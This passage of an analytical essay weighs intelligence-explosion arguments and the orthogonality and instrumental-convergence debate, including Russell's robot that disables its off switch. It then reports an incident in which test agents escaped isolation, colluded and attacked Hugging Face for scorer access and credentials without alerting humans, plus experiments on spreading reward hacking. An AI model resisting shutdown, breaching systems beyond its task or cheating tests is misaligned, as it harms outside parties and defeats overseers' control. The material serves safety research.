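where I is the machine's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is growing, k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly present intelligence affects further growth. When intelligence doubles, growth becomes 2<sup>r</sup> times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

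| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold increase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 23 days | 17 hours | just under 2 years |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth never stops. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that, under the equation, infinitely many of them occur in a finite time, which is two years if r is 2 and about 3.4 years if r is 1.5.

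Nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely intelligent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that one thing that would prevent this is the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to produce an improved AI. When r is 2, the tenth doubling has to happen within 17 hours, but Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely because every way of improving an AI seems to need some minimum time.

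Growth can be fast even with a minimum generation time. If each generation took a month and was twice as capable as the last, capability would multiply by 4,096 in a year. Ord expects an explosion, if one happens, to begin with accelerating growth as machines take over research and shorten the cycle. Growth would then settle into a fast exponential and finally level off.

### Thorstad's objections

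In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reason to expect self-improving machines to grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Growth often accelerates for a while and then slows. In 1960, a well-known model fitted to world population growth predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

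Thorstad finds the existing arguments too weak for the claim. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Bostrom's model is equivalent to setting r at 2, because it assumes that more intelligent machines both work harder on the problem and find it easier. Bostrom based this on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He assumed that the research effort behind it was roughly constant, but that effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

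Thorstad also raises bottlenecks as an objection. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. We can use the same arithmetic to check a guess in Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. Thinking would have to make up about 98% of the work. Running experiments probably takes up more than the remaining 2%, though fast thinkers could design smaller experiments. Thorstad adds that energy, materials and the size of atoms limit how far hardware can improve.

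He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

Whether improvement is linear depends on the scale, however. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used in chess are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so if a program gained 400 points every decade, its rating would rise linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grew tenfold each decade. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also complicates measuring r, because r changes with the scale too. The most useful scale for I measures what feeds back into growth, such as how much research the machines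 can do.

Thorstad's most important objection is that research has diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad calls diminishing returns "a feature of problems, not agents", so he expects them to slow AI researchers as well as human ones.

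Even if he is right, growth could still accelerate if the research workforce grew faster than the problems got harder. Economists describe this with the equation

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

where A is the quality of the technology, E is the research effort, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI systems do all the research on AI, and better software supplies proportionally more research effort, E is proportional to A. The equation then becomes dA/dt = c·A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>, where c is a constant. This is the earlier growth equation with r equal to 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

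The history of chips shows why falling research productivity doesn't rule out accelerating progress. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore accompanied about five doublings of the number of transistors, which makes λ roughly five times β. If better chips had supplied proportionally more chip research, progress would have accelerated despite the diminishing returns. It didn't accelerate because chips could do only a small part of the research and companies had to hire more people. The figure for effort includes spending on equipment, so the ratio for researchers alone would be lower.

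### Estimates from AI research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the ratio λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. This ratio is above 1 exactly when r is, and Chan and colleagues also call it r. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which favours acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

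Chan and colleagues worked out what the central estimates would imply if AI systems did all the research and nothing else held them back. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. After nine more doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

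The value of 1.40 for λ is suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but Ord explains that economists normally expect λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. If λ were 1 and β fell in proportion, r would be about 1.28 and each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. The forecast therefore depends on the individual values of λ and β, which the data cannot yet separate reliably.

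Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort crudely, by counting published authors. Computing power also grew quickly during the same years, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the added computing power, which would make the true r lower than estimated. Two other simplifications could make the true r higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

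A shortage of computing power could prevent an intelligence explosion whatever the value of λ. If AI companies need ever larger experiments to improve ever larger models, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an explosion. They might if small experiments are enough. Nobody outside the companies has the data to determine how large the experiments must be.

AI is also not yet doing all the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that can write entire files. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They judge that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.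 Their central estimates make an explosion after full automation a serious possibility, but they are too uncertain to confidently call it likely.

### Mukunda on knowledge and feedback

*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) applies the argument about diminishing returns to knowledge as a whole. Mukunda accepts that AI has transformed mathematics, and says that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. But he argues that the more people know, the harder it is to learn more. In 1975 the physicist Paul Dirac recalled that in the early days of quantum mechanics a second-rate physicist could easily do first-rate work, but said that by 1975 a first-rate physicist found it hard to do second-rate work.

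This evidence comes from researchers whose brains stayed the same while their problems got harder. Mathematicians had been searching for easy discoveries much longer than quantum physicists, yet the pace of discovery in mathematics jumped in 2026 when machines joined the search. Which discoveries are easy depends partly on who is looking, so diminishing returns are not purely a feature of problems, contrary to Thorstad's view. The jump doesn't refute Mukunda, though, because the machines may be solving the problems within their reach, and progress may slow once those run out. It would support him if each later model solved a smaller share of the remaining problems despite being more capable.

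Mukunda also argues that AI has done best where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics and coding. Cancer research needs years-long experiments on living things, and more intelligence cannot make a patient respond sooner. Kelly makes the same point and calls the belief that thought alone will solve such problems "thinkism". Mukunda adds that the Los Alamos laboratory, with many of the world's best physicists, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the first atomic bombs, while about 80% went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium.

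Better designs could yield more drugs even if testing stays slow. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, and one candidate in ten works. A machine that designed drugs instantly would only shorten the process from ten years to eight. But if half of its candidates worked, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Mukunda acknowledges that intelligence might improve the success rate, but this could matter more than he allows. Los Alamos also shows that a small part of a budget can be essential, since the plants would have been useless without a bomb design.

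The argument is weaker against an explosion in AI research itself, because AI experiments run on computers. Software could improve very quickly while medicine advanced only as fast as clinical trials allowed.

### Limits on speed and limits on height

Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and slow experiments limit the speed of progress but don't set a maximum. Even with r at 0.5, the equation gives a thousandfold increase after 75 years and keeps rising. A maximum has to come from something else, and Ord lists several possibilities. Even a perfect reasoner could not predict a chaotic system far ahead, or win a game from a hopeless position. A given amount of matter and energy can support only so much intelligence. Silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might impose a lower ceiling, but engineers could raise it by changing their methods.

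| Argument | What it would limit | Does it rely on an analogy with people or other evolved minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Every mind is specialised | Height | Yes |
| Brilliant individuals do not take over the world | Both | Yes |
| Gains in one mental ability cost others | Height | Yes, when the evidence comes from brains |
| Science advances at a steady pace | Speed | Yes, since people did the research |
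| Ideas get harder to find | Speed | Partly, since the measurements come from human research |
| Experiments and training runs take time | Speed | No |
| Physics limits computation | Height | No |

The arguments that depend least on facts about people are also the least specific. Physics certainly limits intelligence, but nobody has shown that the limit is close to human intelligence, and the brain shows only that it is no lower. The time needed for experiments differs greatly between fields and may fall as researchers find better methods.

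Superintelligence could arise without an intelligence explosion, since a machine that improved at an ordinary pace for decades could still come to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. Thorstad points out, however, that a slower emergence of powerful machines would give people more time to react and competing projects more time to catch up, so a single system would be less likely to dominate the rest.

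## From human minds to the aims and dangers of superintelligence

Whether powerful machines arrive quickly or slowly, the danger depends on what they would do. Step 5 is the claim that a superintelligence would have certain aims and would be dangerous because of them. People often reason from the human mind here too. Two well-known arguments of this kind are that machines will be safe because they will lack the human wish to dominate, and that they will be safe because a truly intelligent machine will have human common sense.

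### The wish to dominate

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book, Steven Pinker argues that human reasoning comes together with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because human intelligence is a product of natural selection, a competitive process. Engineers need not give a machine those goals. Pinker compares the fear that robots will conquer us to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

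In the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador add evidence from animals. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

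This is a good reply to the argument that people are clever and conquer others, so a cleverer machine will conquer us. But it shows only that a machine need not have one particular motive. A machine might still seize control for some other reason, such as needing control to achieve a different goal.

The claim that AI has escaped natural selection also needs qualifying. Training is a kind of selection, but it keeps the changes to a network that earn higher scores, rather than those that help it survive. If programs could copy themselves with variations and compete for computers, the ones best at persisting would become more common. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes three researchers, including the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who warn that AI capable of evolving might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Language models also learn from human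 writing, which is full of ambition and rivalry, so they could reproduce some human motives without having evolved them.

### The orthogonality thesis

Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People who fear superintelligence agree, and their case depends on it, because it implies that intelligence does not bring kindness any more than it brings a wish to dominate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His standard example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

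The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend this modest claim and then argue as though they had shown that hostile AI is likely. A machine that cares about people is just as possible as one that cares about paperclips. To show that superintelligence is dangerous, one also has to show that many of its possible goals would lead it to harm people.

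### A robot that fetches coffee

The usual argument for this is that almost any goal makes certain other things useful. A machine cannot make paperclips or cure diseases while it is switched off, so whatever its goal is, it has a reason to stay on. Staying on would then be an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with some other goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro also list gaining resources, improving oneself and protecting one's final goal from change as instrumental goals.

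The AI researcher Stuart Russell gave a simple example in an online exchange with LeCun, Zador and others in 2019, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee, and a person might switch it off on the way. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and nothing else can go wrong. The robot could first disable its off switch, but that takes time and adds a 2% chance that the café will have closed. The invented numbers give

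| Plan | Chance of coffee |
|---|---|
| Go straight to the café | 90% |
| Disable the switch, then go | 98% |

A robot that picks the plan more likely to succeed will disable its off switch. Its calculation has no term for fear, pride or a survival instinct. In Russell's version, the robot can press a button that switches off the *person*, with no downside, so even a tiny risk of interruption is enough to make it press the button.

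LeCun replied that the robot's reason for staying on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a single errand, but a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied for years would have that reason throughout. His main reply was that designers would add safeguards to the objective, just as carmakers fit brakes. This works in the example. If the robot loses half the value of a coffee for disabling the switch, that plan is worth 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48, less than the 0.90 for going straight there. But the penalty covers only the action the designers thought of. The robot might instead send the person on an errand, and another participant, Richard Mallah, pointed out that there are too many such cases to list.

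Zador objected that attacking people would be a risky and unnatural solution, since they could retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its switch. Russell answered that he also wants to prevent robots that nobody can switch off.

They also disagreed about how careful designers are. LeCun said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He also mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped choosing posts to maximize clicks. Russell took this as support for his own view, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Facebook did correct the mistake, which favours LeCun. But its software, unlike the coffee robot, had no means of resisting the correction.

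Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot assigns a 10% chance to its trip causing some unforeseen harm, ten times as bad as the coffee is good, and expects the person to switch it off only in that case. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. The remedy depends on the robot staying uncertain and on the person recognising the danger in time.

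Russell's example shows that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without any evolved drive, but not how often real machines will act on such reasons. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* argues that both sides should have discussed how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy, or one that a machine would learn. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the debate, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not.

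### Common sense and knowing what people meant

Russell has also asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a 2019 newspaper article, replies that such a machine would lack general intelligence, which requires common sense, values and social judgement. She expects a machine's goals to develop with the rest of its intelligence as it takes part in human culture, so nobody could "insert" a bad one. Pinker similarly finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand a request.

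Their objection works against stories in which the machine misunderstands its instructions. Current language models seldom interpret everyday requests in an absurdly literal way, and a superintelligence would presumably do so even less. But a machine could understand what people meant and still do something else. A tax adviser who exploits a loophole may know exactly what the legislators intended. Similarly, the climate system might know that its makers want to live, yet act on whatever goal its training produced.

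Mitchell could answer that general intelligence brings values as well as knowledge. Values and intelligence do develop together in most people. But con artists understand other people's feelings well and use this to rob them, so the connection is loose even in humans. Mitchell admits that she cannot prove her view. It is most plausible for machines that learn from human culture, as language models do, and researchers can test it by checking whether those machines act on the values they can describe.

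She also doubts that a machine could combine flexible thought with a computer's speed and precision. She quotes Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that a thinking computer might be bad at adding, because its conscious level could not use its circuits to add, just as we cannot use our nerve cells to. This obstacle has turned out to be easy to get around, because a language model that is unreliable at long sums can write and run a short program to do them, as the models in the ConceptARC study could.

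### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) directly address the question of goals and intelligence, and reconstruct the standard argument as follows.

1. Machines could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

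They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid. In the first premise it means general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back and ask what is worth doing. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a greater intellect should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A program can play Go better than any human without modelling anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for instance, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon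 see no principled reason why a machine that can think this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider both thoughts but would have no reason to act on the second, because it can only judge whether another goal is better by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to. It will usually keep its goal, but it might change it if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, since changing would then save paperclips.

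Häggström allows one way reflection could make the machine good. This would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would move the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three hold, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival.

The charge of equivocation fails because one definition fits both premises. Müller and Cannon themselves quote Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This ability is general because it covers many situations, and instrumental because it does not determine which goals the agent has. A Go program with this ability would take the off switch into account because the switch affects whether it wins, and it would not need to judge whether winning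 is worthwhile. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence probably also requires outstanding skill at ethical reasoning, but a machine could use that skill to win people's trust for any purpose.

Müller and Cannon's objection does show that Häggström's reply assumes an agent with one fixed final goal by which it judges everything. Häggström concedes that his defence of such goals is partly circular. People do not seem to have such a goal, and nobody has shown that trained networks do. A machine with vaguer or conflicting goals might change them on reflection, for better or worse.

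The argument also needs more premises, since "can go with any goals" establishes only a possibility. A fuller version would be:

1. Engineers could build a machine that is far better than people at reaching goals in nearly every kind of situation.
2. Such a machine could have almost any final goal.
3. Many of those goals would give it reason to gain resources and prevent interference, at people's expense.
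4. Developers cannot reliably give it a goal that avoids this.
5. Once it acted, people could not stop it.

If all five are true, building the machine would be very risky. This version uses "intelligence" in only one sense, but the third, fourth and fifth premises depend on facts about machines and their makers, which no definition can settle. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. Their disagreement with Häggström is therefore narrower than it appears.

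### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on the third and fourth premises. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

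Many of the agents had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete as specified. They looked for ways to cheat and soon found a way to produce the right answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they tried to find out how it worked. The investigators had AI systems label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one.

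| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

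This resembles the coffee robot in that the agents sought access and credentials because these seemed useful for passing a test. None of the reasons in the table is a wish to rule anyone. LeCun and Zador were probably right that machines would not have an evolved urge to dominate, but the attack happened without one. Pinker expected engineers to test an AI before giving it power, but here the harm happened during a test. His remark that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab is out of date, since the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.

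The incident is also evidence about common sense. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data because it considered this manipulative. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents that could state the relevant rule still broke it, so knowing what people want was not enough to make them do it.

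Other behaviour fits the coffee robot less well. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account of the investigation, calls this "peer altruism" and says the agents pressured each other "in a very human way". A reader suggested a simpler description, that the system was trying very hard to complete the task and found communication useful. This description doesn't easily explain why an agent would sacrifice its own score, unless it had little to lose. At least one agent gave that reason, writing that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

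The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. They did not have time to check the labels in the table carefully. An agent's written reasoning can also leave out the real causes of its behaviour. The investigation did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

### Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating

Experiments can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in a single incident. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would be checked against a set of tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail a test that required 2 + 2 to equal 5, for example. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if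 they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by adding a line that returned 5 for that one sum.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' submissions and changed one thing at a time. The table shows results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What Vaid added | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
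|---|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 4% | 94% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted, with no teammates' work to see | 6% | 44% |
| A chat message in which the cheater recommends the cheat | 64% | 63% |
| A chat message in which an honest agent warns against it | 64% | 21% |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

Peer pressure may be a fair description of the first row, but it doesn't explain the next two rows well. Many agents cheated when they had no teammates' work to copy, and the cheater's encouragement made no difference. A person who gave in to peer pressure would probably respond to encouragement.

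Vaid considers two other explanations. The mark "accepted" may act as permission, or the record may supply a method that works. The last row suggests that both matter. The same cheat was available in both conditions. Fewer agents used it after the audit, but 68% still did. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because a note that an audit reversed the acceptance is also evidence that the method doesn't work.

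Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a measure that ran from 0 when the model worked alone to 1 when it had explicit permission to cheat. The model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a mark. This modestly supports the idea of permission, since the margins of error overlap.

A person who learns that cheating pays may become a habitual cheat, but the agents' habit was less lasting. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen cheating accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on what was in the conversation.

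The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so capable language models do not inevitably copy cheats. Vaid suggests that training may partly explain the difference between models, but notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

### What "curiosity" and "peer pressure" leave out

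Words for human motives can summarise a pattern of behaviour without identifying its cause. The 44 agents labelled as exploring opportunistically might seem curious. Training might have rewarded exploration because it often uncovered something useful, the agents might have been repeating the way programmers write about puzzles, or they might have valued new information for its own sake. An experimenter could begin to distinguish between these explanations by offering agents information that could not affect their score. If they stopped looking, that would support the first explanation. Inferring from the word "peers" that the agents felt loyalty would be an example of the ascription fallacy.

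Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objects to phrases such as "rogue agency" in reports of the attack, and describes a language model as a probabilistic engine for predicting text. The objection is useful, but this description doesn't identify the cause either, because it applies equally to the model that copied nearly every accepted cheat and the one that copied none.

The remedy depends on the cause. If acceptance acts as permission, developers should mark work as accepted only after stricter checks. If the record supplies a method, they should delete the cheats from it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to trace the "motives" behind such incidents to the conditions of training and use.

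### Which dangers depend on being like us

Some imagined dangers require a machine to have humanlike motives, but many require only that it be capable, and others arise because it lacks something people have.

| Danger | What the machine needs or lacks | Does it require superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| It conquers people out of pride or revenge | Needs humanlike motives | Yes, to succeed against everyone |
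| It takes resources or resists shutdown for the sake of another goal | Needs capability and a badly chosen goal | Only for the most extreme outcomes |
| People use it for war, crime or manipulation | Needs capability | No |
| People rely on it for work it does badly | Lacks judgement or reliability | No |

Pinker, LeCun and Zador give good reasons to doubt the first danger, but those reasons don't apply to the other three. LeCun and Zador themselves expect people to use AI in weapons and list failures in life-critical systems among the real risks. A machine could also manipulate people without having humanlike feelings.

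Dennett described the last danger, in which people hand authority to clueless machines. This danger should shrink as machines become more reliable, but the second danger may grow, since a machine that seldom makes mistakes will pursue a bad goal more effectively. Evidence that machines still lack lasting learning or good judgement is therefore reassuring about some dangers and worrying about others.

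Cotra's personal impression was that the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though she notes that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to deceive people. The attack depended on both great capability and poor judgement. The agents broke into another company to learn about a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. Better judgement might have prevented the attack, but it would not have made the agents honest, because they already had the answers and could have submitted them without the attack.
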